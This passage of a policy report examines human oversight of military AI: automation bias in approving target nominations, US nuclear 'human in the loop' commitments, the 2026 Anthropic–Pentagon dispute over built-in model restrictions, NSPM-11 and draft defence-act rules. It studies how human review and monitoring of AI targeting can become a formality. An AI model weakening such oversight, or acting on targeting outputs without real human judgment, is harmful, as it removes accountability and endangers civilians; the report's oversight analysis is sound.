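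Greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem either. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 50 correct nominations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

### A constructed review of 1,000 nominations

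Suppose a program nominates 1,000 people and 10 percent of them, or 100 people, should not be on the list. These numbers are hypothetical, not an estimate of what happened in Gaza. At 20 seconds per nomination, one person could review the whole list in 5.6 hours. At 10 minutes each, the review would take one person 167 hours, or a team of 20 a little over eight hours.

The error rate and the 20 seconds come from the anonymous officers. The number of nominations, the 10 minutes and the share of errors that reviewers catch are assumptions.

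| Review | Hours | Approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each; reviewers catch a fifth of the errors and reject nothing else | 5.6 | 980 | 80 | 8.2% |
| 20 seconds each; reviewers reject a fifth of all nominations at random | 5.6 | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| 10 minutes each; reviewers catch four fifths of the errors and reject nothing else | 167 | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |

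If reviewers catch 20 of the 100 errors, 80 wrong targets pass. That could happen if they check only whether the target is male and a fifth of the wrongly marked people are women. The review would then prevent 20 mistaken attacks, but an approved name would be almost as likely to be wrong as an unreviewed one.

The longer review prevents 60 more errors but takes about 161 more hours, or 2.7 hours for each error prevented. This result depends on the assumption that ten minutes of review raises the catch rate to four fifths. If the officers spend the ten minutes rereading the same faulty data, they may catch no more errors than they would in 20 seconds.

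Each error that passes review may also kill more than one person. The lower of the limits that the officers reported for junior militants was 15 bystanders per strike. If each of the 80 strikes killed that many, 1,200 more people would die. Commanders can reduce that number by lowering the limit, even if they can't improve the program or the review.

A staff shortage does not necessarily explain the 20-second reviews. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre early in the war. If a third of them were on duty at any time and everyone on duty reviewed targets, they could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names and finished in under three days. At five hours per name, the longest time in the Post's account, they would have needed about 77 days. Many of those soldiers surely had other work, so the real times would be longer, but the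 army still had options other than a 20-second review or none.

### Evidence that an approval was more than formal

The time spent on a review is somewhat better evidence of real scrutiny than a signature is. Nobody can check several sources in 20 seconds, so a very short review is good evidence that the approval was a formality, but a long review doesn't prove that it wasn't.

The rejection rate is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. In the table, reviewers who reject a fifth of the nominations at random turn down 200 people, while reviewers who catch a fifth of the errors and reject nobody else turn down 20. Both groups let 80 wrong targets pass, but a commander who looked only at rejections might consider the first group stricter.

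An army could test its reviewers by adding nominations to the queue that it already knows are right or wrong. Suppose it adds 50 of each. A reviewer who rejects 40 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones is exercising judgment, while one who rejects 10 of each is not. The test has to include right nominations because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

The IDF has described the Gospel's goal as a "complete match" between its recommendations and the identification made by a person, according to Northeast Herald. Such a match wouldn't prove that the program is accurate or that analysts are checking it carefully. Careful analysts using an excellent program would produce one, but so would analysts who approve everything a bad program recommends. To tell these cases apart, analysts would have to record their own identification before seeing the program's,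 as participants did in the aircraft experiments.

The most useful record of an individual strike would include what the officer consulted besides the program's output, and whether that information came from a different source. Investigators would then need to compare the approval with what they later learned about the target, which is possible only if the army doesn't automatically record everyone it kills as a militant. The IDF's published account describes an independent examination of each suggestion but gives no figures on how many suggestions analysts rejected or how many approvals later proved wrong.

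## Nuclear weapons and a human-decision rule that reaches supporting information

According to officers who used Lavender in Gaza, the army required them to approve each target but not to examine the intelligence behind it. The United States adopted a broader rule for nuclear weapons, requiring a human in the loop both for carrying out the president's decisions on their use and for actions critical to informing those decisions. Because the rule is defined by a decision rather than a weapon, it can cover software that does not fire weapons.

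### The commitments and their legal force

The American wording comes from the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised that a person would stay in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former National Security Council official Pranay Vaddi recalls that the promise appeared in a paragraph about unintended escalation, such as the accidental use of a weapon. He says it was the first such promise by any of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

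In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly made nearly the same promise, to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. They also promised a process that gives leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis. The document is a working paper for a conference on the treaty, so these promises are political and not legally binding. It doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to older software with fixed rules.

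In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. The American readout doesn't mention the information used to make the decision or any way of checking compliance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that limits on nuclear AI would be hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections.

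Congress put a limited commitment into law about a month later. Its defence act for fiscal year 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*) makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists three ways that could happen: through the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions. A president can't cancel the statute by memorandum, but it sets no penalty or approval procedure.

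Section 1638 also leaves out "informing". Its opening part, which only expresses the opinion of Congress, supports using AI to strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets the policy as allowing AI in both.

### What "informing" covers

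In October 2024 the Biden administration applied the posture review's sentence to AI. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited agencies from using AI with the "intent or purpose" of removing people from the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

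The framework was an order to government agencies, not a law, so a later president could withdraw it. But the nuclear clause was firmer than much of the rest because it was on the list of prohibited uses, which an agency's chief AI officer could not waive. The officer could waive the testing and training requirements for other risky AI for a year at a time.

A rule that omitted the word "informing" would allow a president to decide alone based on a false warning. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position, because it decided to fire after the software had classified the aircraft as a missile. Read literally, "informing" covers analyzing satellite and radar data, judging that an attack is under way, and listing the possible responses that advisers give the president.

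A literal reading would be impractical, though. Suppose satellites register 10,000 heat sources a day, from forest fires to rocket launches, and software discards all but 20. If a person had to approve every discard, one would come up roughly every nine seconds. The clause applies only to "critical" actions, but the framework doesn't define the word. A sensible reading might let the software discard the obvious fires and require a person to confirm any warning before it goes to the president. Even then, the software could discard a real launch without anybody noticing.

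The words "intent or purpose" leave a larger gap. An agency might buy warning software to save time and find, after a year of correct alerts, that its analysts confirm whatever the software shows. The agency never intended to remove anyone, and an analyst still presses the button. DiNapoli criticizes talk about the loop for ignoring what people do earlier in a process. The nuclear clause largely avoids that criticism because it covers earlier steps, but it still sets no minimum for what the person in the loop must do.

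Some commanders wanted fewer approvals. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. He told senators in February 2020 that the armed forces should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, to decide at "the speed of relevance". He was asked about military decisions in general, and wanted people to keep making the ones with ethical weight. Warning software that worked this way could pass on an assessment unless somebody stopped it. The posture review's wording would rule that out wherever the assessment was critical to the president's decision.

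### After the June 2026 memorandum

President Trump very probably ended the framework's bar on 5 June 2026. His memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but "associated guidance" very likely includes it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* notes that the Biden administration wrote the framework to fulfil a requirement of the earlier memorandum and published the two together.

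The public text of the new memorandum has no nuclear clause. Trump ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due by 3 September. Either could restore the bar, but the public won't know if only the annex does. Meanwhile, the memorandum requires all AI in national security to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would meet that standard.

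The other commitments don't depend on the framework. Section 1638 is still law. The posture review and the three-country paper predate the memorandum that Trump rescinded, so they are not guidance associated with it, though any administration can replace its predecessor's posture review. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, an article on bills from the first half of 2026, describes a ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions as "already reflected in DOD policy". The general promise therefore probably stands, but agencies no longer have a public, explicit order not to use AI to take people out of the steps that inform the president.

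In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal year 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Unlike section 1638, this would be a firm ban, but it would cover only the decision itself. The draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act.

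### Which layers each text covers

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists the five functions of nuclear command in US doctrine as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. A slightly different division shows more clearly where AI could enter. Sensors detect a possible attack, and analysts judge whether the warning is real. Communications carry warnings to the president and orders to the forces. Planners prepare options, and the president gives an order that crews carry out.

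In the table, the "informing and executing" texts are the 2022 posture review, the three-country paper and the 2024 framework.

| Layer | "Informing and executing" texts | Biden and Xi's statement | Section 1638 | Senate draft for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Only if the action is critical to the decision | No | No specific rule | No |
| Warning analysis | Yes | No | No specific rule; Congress welcomes AI in warning networks | No |
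| Communications | Yes in principle, but unclear for routing | No | Only the validation of messages from command authorities | No |
| Options | Yes, if critical to the decision | No | No specific rule | No |
| Order | Yes | The decision, not its execution | Its execution | The decision to launch or detonate |

The narrower texts mostly concern the order to use nuclear weapons, while many proposals for nuclear AI concern the information and analysis that come before it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI could give leaders more time by processing large volumes of satellite and radar data. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, opposes reducing human involvement in launch decisions but wants the Department of Defense to use large language models to understand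 how one side's move might provoke the other to escalate.

The Senate draft would allow Peters's proposal, even if a model's forecast persuaded the president to choose one option over another. The "informing" texts wouldn't forbid the proposal either, but they would require a person to stay involved in producing the forecast if it was critical to the decision.

That person might not be able to tell whether the forecast was right. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists features of lower-risk applications, including time for human review, clear criteria for evaluating the output, and a way to isolate the system if it fails. Analysts can review an escalation forecast for months before a crisis, but they have no record of nuclear exchanges to test it against. Engineers can test warning software on ordinary rocket launches, but analysts have only minutes to review a real alert.

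### Communications, the hard case

Communications carry both information to the president and the orders that go out. Section 1638 protects the validation of orders, which establishes that a message comes from someone with authority to send it, but it has no specific rule on which warnings reach the president or how quickly.

Imagine that a satellite reports a missile launch and the president has ten minutes to respond. A ground radar could show that nothing is coming, normally within eight minutes. But the network is damaged, and a controller keeps capacity free for launch orders, which delays the radar report by three minutes. An analyst confirms the satellite warning, the president orders a launch, and crews carry out the order. There is a human in the loop at each of these steps, but the radar report that could have prevented the launch arrives one minute after the president's deadline.

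In hindsight, the delay was obviously critical to informing the president, but nobody could have picked out that routing choice in advance from thousands of others. US doctrine requires nuclear command to be timely and survivable, so a damaged network can't wait for a person to approve each routing choice.

Security software could cause the same problem. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense, but they mention that work continues on cybersecurity for nuclear command, without describing a particular system. If a security system automatically disconnected a computer it flagged as possibly hacked by an enemy, and that computer relayed radar data, the president would lose some information even though the system had worked as designed.

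As on a battlefield network, people can still set limits in advance. They can require, for instance, that radar reports never wait behind other traffic and that the president's staff see an alert when one is late. But no one is then in the loop for each routing choice, so the "informing and executing" wording either requires too many approvals for a network or lets officials decide that routing isn't critical. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The need for such safeguards is greatest in communications.

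### Whether the model would work in conventional war

A conventional version of the rule would require a human in the loop for every action critical to informing a decision to attack. The most obvious difficulty is scale. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while Israel struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza in about two months. Scale alone doesn't rule out human review of planned strikes, however. If five steps informed each strike and a person spent ten minutes on each step, reviewing 22,000 strikes would take about 18,300 hours, which a hundred people working eight hours a day could finish in 23 days. Air-defence crews, though, may not have ten minutes in total.

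Delegation is a harder problem for extending the nuclear rule to conventional war. Only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, so officials can trace the information behind that decision. In conventional war, thousands of officers may approve attacks, and nearly every report on an army's network informs one of them. The same wording would cover either almost all of this information or only what each unit chose to call critical.

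Conventional war has one advantage for oversight because it produces evidence of how well human review works. A command that carries out thousands of strikes can compare its approvals with what it later learns about the targets. Real nuclear warnings are too rare to show how often analysts catch a false one. A conventional rule could therefore require proof that the review works, while a nuclear rule has to rely more on tests, exercises and the presence of a person.

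The 2024 framework already contained a similar rule for conventional strikes. It prohibited agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, or to detect whether civilians were present, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff responsible for the estimates. The rule would have covered software like the Israeli program that gave commanders a green light based on phone counts, if an American agency had used it.

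The framework also presumed that AI was "high impact" if it significantly influenced whether an agency classified someone as a suspected terrorist and that label could affect the person's safety. An American version of Lavender would have needed realistic testing, trained operators and measures against automation bias, unless a chief AI officer waived these requirements.

Neither rule depended on whether the software was a weapon, and neither required a person to approve each output. They seem a better model for conventional war than the nuclear clause, because an agency can identify a casualty estimate much more easily than an action "critical to informing" an officer's decision. But a list covers only the uses its drafters thought of. A network controller wouldn't obviously count as high impact, since commanders don't base strikes on routing choices. Trump's memorandum also very probably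 rescinded both rules, along with the nuclear bar.

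## Washington in 2026 and the attempts to rewrite the rules

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum was part of a wider argument in Washington that year about who sets the limits on military AI and which software those limits cover. An AI company, the armed forces, the president and both chambers of Congress all tried to set limits, but they disagreed on what those limits should be.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

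Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted its contract to bar the military from using its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company had to allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

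The Pentagon has a serious case. Voters can remove a government whose military policy they dislike, but they have no such power over a software company. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the software will do what the plan requires. Directive 3000.09 allows the Department of Defense to field autonomous weapons after a senior review, so Anthropic's terms would have been stricter than the government's own policy.

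Anthropic's position is just as easy to defend. A promise to use Claude lawfully would not have ruled out fully autonomous weapons, because the directive permits them and the department can rewrite the directive without Congress. The company that trains a model may also know better than its customer where the model is unreliable. A customer can normally buy elsewhere if a supplier won't sell for a certain purpose. The supply chain label went further by letting the department stop other contractors from using Anthropic's products in their military work.

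As AP describes the two limits, neither would have stopped Claude from sorting intelligence or suggesting targets to an officer who then decided whether to attack. NOTUS relays a report that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, though it is unclear what Claude contributed to each one. The company's dispute with the Pentagon seems to have been mostly about fully autonomous weapons, which the directive already covers, rather than targeting support.

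Anthropic brought cases in California and Washington, D.C., under different rules on supply chain risks. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in the other case (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

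The Washington court split two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department thought its contract allowed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the label depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Trump had nominated both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush had nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

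The rulings are compatible because the California judge objected to how the government treated a critic, while the Washington majority assessed a risk from the company's conduct. Neither ruling depended on whether a person must approve an attack. The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it for defence work, but doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government. Anthropic said at the time that it was considering further review.

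The majority's reasoning might apply to sensible restrictions too. Suppose a supplier trained a targeting model to refuse to nominate a building until someone had checked for civilians. The supplier would consider this a safety feature, but the department might object that the function could fail during an operation. The department could avoid this conflict by requiring the refusal in the contract.

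### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April the US armed forces approved a new edition of their joint targeting manual without announcing it. The manual isn't classified, but the latest public edition is from 2018. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning systems "in which a human initiates actions". The chapter predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' own AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

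This definition of "in the loop" depends on who starts an action, while the usual one depends on who approves it. A program that proposes bombing a fuel depot and then waits for an officer's approval is hard to place under the manual's definition, because the software acts first but the officer decides whether to strike. The future arrangement is easier to classify, because a person who monitors actions that AI has started is on the loop. That person has to notice a mistake in time to stop it.

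Much also depends on which actions the AI may start. An AI system initiates an action whether it moves a surveillance drone towards the depot or launches a missile at it. Many commanders would allow only the drone movement, but the passages Bloomberg quotes don't distinguish between the two.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the manual, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes the future. But like the nuclear rule, the statement doesn't specify which decisions count as critical, and it doesn't commit anyone to continuing the present practice.

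The manual warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames, so it was probably not a reaction to the quarrel with Anthropic.

AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference he could see AI determining which targets to hit. He added that people would need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it". The manual alone doesn't authorise anyone to field such a system. If the system is an autonomous weapon, the directive still applies, and it requires a senior review unless the weapon is exempt.

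### The June memorandum

On 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a review every year after that. The update must ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and that its AI systems respect commanders' authority.

Because the order refers to AI systems in general, the Pentagon could use the update to bring targeting software under the directive, but it doesn't have to. The memorandum doesn't mention decision-support systems or AI that controls military networks, and the directive to be updated is still a directive on weapons.

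The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents clear lines of accountability as one of the memorandum's aims. The relevant section is narrower. It forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", requires them to respect civil liberties and privacy law, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting "these obligations". A commander who approves a strike on the wrong building must still answer for it under the law of war, but this section adds nothing to that duty.

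The section also doesn't settle Anthropic's complaint about surveillance. The company wanted a limit in its own contract, but the memorandum forbids only surveillance that is illegal or that the government has not authorised.

The memorandum is much more direct about the Pentagon's main worry about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits, but they may grant exceptions for up to a year.

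It is less clear whether a refusal built into a model would break this rule. If the rule covers only a supplier's power to interfere after delivery, a model that has always refused certain tasks might be allowed. If "prevent use of" covers any task the model refuses, Anthropic's limits would break the rule wherever Anthropic enforced them through the model. Given its position in court, the Pentagon would presumably prefer the second reading.

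The rule protects a unit from losing its targeting software in the middle of a battle, but it also prevents a supplier from switching off a faulty model. If a supplier discovers that its latest model labels school buses as military trucks, it can warn the military, but the memorandum leaves the correction to the government. A slow response at headquarters could then mean more strikes on buses.

### The update to Directive 3000.09

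The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it, as happened with the targeting manual. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a new text mentions decision support or networks. The 2023 version, the latest public one, probably covers neither.

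Before the deadline, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what the department was considering. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS. He feared that taking people out of these decisions would make it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce.

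The annual review partly addresses Rounds's concern, but it also means the department could move the boundary every year without a vote in Congress. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive in 2023, told NOTUS that possible changes didn't worry him as much, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law that humans decide whether to use force.

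Outside experts disagree about how much to change the rules. CSIS wants targeting software to count as a weapon system, while a more cautious proposal published by Just Security would update the existing definitions without replacing them.

### What the House and Senate texts would cover

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2027 would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The examples are "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". Weaponeering means choosing the type and quantity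 of weapons to use against a target.

This wording would end the directive's focus on the weapon. In the depot example, it would cover the separate programs that nominated the depot, matched it with an aircraft and recommended the attack. Software that assesses the damage afterwards isn't among the provision's examples, but it could be covered if its assessment influenced a decision to strike again. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the provision would be a "big change".

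But the House committee left the content of the guidelines to the Pentagon. The quoted text doesn't require human approval of each recommendation, a minimum review time or evidence from a separate source. The Pentagon could comply by issuing strict tests or a few pages of general advice.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put more of the rules into the bill itself. Its draft would require personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive. The Arms Control Association reports that systems would also have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to NOTUS, the draft would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Senate draft therefore covers planning too, but it does so by setting requirements for how people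 use AI rather than by ordering an expansion of the directive.

Much of this text came from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted as a basis. The committee also took substantial parts from a separate proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. It was less specific about preventing domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' bills.

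The Arms Control Association sees the draft as an attempt to spell out what appropriate judgment requires, while NOTUS objects that it doesn't detail what that judgment would look like. Both have a point. Under the draft, a system must give its operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop it, manual control if something fails, and adequate monitoring data. It must also record the data and logic behind target selection. A system could meet all these requirements while its operator approved sixty targets an hour without looking closely at any of them.

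Records and tests might reveal that problem. The draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, where investigators could find an error that no single officer had noticed. It would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, so it might have to do far more work with much less money.

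Neither committee is hostile to military AI. The Senate committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, its draft also orders a department-wide system for using AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) describes both bills as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy, but finds that innovation is generally a bright spot in the relationship between Congress and the Pentagon.

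### The unfinished defence act

The House committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee approved its own on 12 June by 18 to 9. The full House passed a bill on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The House may have changed the committee's planning provision before the final vote, so the committee's wording is only a guide to what the House may bring to negotiations.

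A motion to begin Senate debate on the bill failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats opposed it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost, so the vote is weak evidence about support for the AI provisions.

On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to put robust limits into the act. No final text appears to have emerged by early December. The negotiators can keep either committee's provisions, both or neither. The House committee's clearer description of the software covered would fit well with the Senate committee's more demanding duties.

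### A command for autonomous warfare

Meanwhile, Hegseth started to reorganise the armed forces around drones. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November gives the team until the end of December to confer with Congress about the command's powers. The Pentagon would propose a commander to Trump by 7 January 2027, and the command would begin operating by 1 October 2027.

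Sources disagree about whether Congress must approve the command. Vincent writes that it needs authorisation in law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, although its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. That account is more specific and has a precedent in US Space Command, which Trump re-established in 2019. Either way, the Senate would have to confirm the commander. If Congress does nothing, the November memo says Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

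Section 917 of the Senate committee's draft would authorise a similar command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing. This could get useful drones into service faster, since soldiers who find a fault could get it fixed without going through several organisations. But the command would also help judge the safety of weapons it was under pressure to field quickly.

The approved mission refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which doesn't obviously include software that nominates targets on a headquarters computer or routes data. The separation between such software and unmanned systems may not last, because Army guidance issued on 1 October to carry out the project calls for faster fielding of autonomous fires, such as artillery, and of systems for reconnaissance and target acquisition. Autonomous guns need a source of targets, so one organisation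 may end up buying both the guns and the software that finds the targets.

### The texts applied to Maven and a network controller

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI platform for finding and managing targets. The table compares how the 2026 texts would treat it and a network controller, assuming people still decide whether to carry out each attack.

| Text | Maven | Network controller |
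|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's requested limits | Claude could suggest targets but not run a fully autonomous weapon | No limit on ordinary military routing |
| April targeting manual | AI might start actions while people monitor | No specific rule in the published extracts |
| NSPM-11 | Testing and controllability required; suppliers can't disable it | The same, if the controller uses AI |
| House committee provision | Covered | Covered only if it is intended to influence decisions on force |
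| Senate committee draft | Appropriate human judgment required when it plans attacks | Probably not covered unless it is part of a covered system |

The House provision would make the biggest difference to Maven, because it names target development and engagement recommendation as examples. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon might argue that some detailed requirements, such as records of target selection, apply only to weapons. The Coons-Reed bill lists AI capabilities separately, which suggests that it is meant to cover more than weapons. The final text would need to specify which duties apply to weapons and which apply to AI capabilities.

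Whether the House provision covers a network controller depends on the word "intended". Suppose a controller drops the wide view of the depot, so the officer never sees the bus at the gate. The controller has materially influenced the decision, but its designers may have intended only to keep the link working. The Biden administration's nuclear rule had a similar weakness because it also depended on intent.

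The kind of controller DARPA wants is more likely to be covered. If it ranks data by its value to a commander's mission, supporting operational decisions is part of its purpose. An ordinary router would probably not be covered, even if it dropped the same view of the bus. Congress could close this gap by covering systems that are "intended or reasonably likely" to influence a decision about using force. That wording could also cover a lot of harmless network equipment, so it would need a further limit, for example to links that carry data for approving strikes.

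The Senate draft's record-keeping rule has a related gap. Records of target selection might show why Maven proposed the depot, but not necessarily what data the network had delayed or dropped before the officer approved the strike.

NSPM-11 covers both systems most easily, since it applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt. But it calls only for people to be able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An engineer who restores the wide view after the strike has taken corrective action, even though it comes too late to protect the passengers on the bus.

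### Would such rules slow lawful operations?

The most common objection is that more rules will slow operations and give an advantage to an enemy with fewer rules. In his memorandum, Trump blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that held back AI. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, supports oversight of AI planning tools, but he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be difficult to loosen restrictions in time as the tools improve.

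To illustrate Bender's worry, suppose a supplier releases a better model every 30 days and each review takes 45 days. By the time a unit receives a model, the supplier has already released the next one, and it releases another 15 days later, so the unit is always one or two versions behind. If the newer versions are better at recognising civilians, the delay could lead to more civilian deaths.

One reply draws on Clark's description of how AI changes planning. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check each other's work as they go. AI may consider the same factors, but people can hardly tell how it reached its answer. Some of the time AI saves therefore comes from removing checks. If planning used to take twelve hours and now takes ten minutes with AI, adding a one-hour independent check would still make the plan ready almost eleven hours sooner.

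That reply works for planned strikes but much less well for air defence or network control, where decisions can't wait an hour. But neither bill, as reported, would require approval of every output. The Pentagon could meet most of the requirements with tests before fielding and records that the system keeps automatically, neither of which has to delay an individual strike. The requirements would mainly slow the fielding of new software, which is the delay Bender worries about.

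Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone systems suggests a way to limit that delay. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. Under the memo, systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. This leaves the existing gap for non-weapon systems that could supply a weapon with bad data.

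To apply the same approach to targeting software, the department would need a way to recognise a material change. A new version of a language model may produce different answers to questions its supplier did not test, so the department would need a fixed set of test cases to run on every version. NSPM-11 gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, but it requires publication only "where appropriate".

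## The United Nations talks and the voluntary declarations

The House and Senate provisions would bind only US forces, even if Congress passed them unchanged. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

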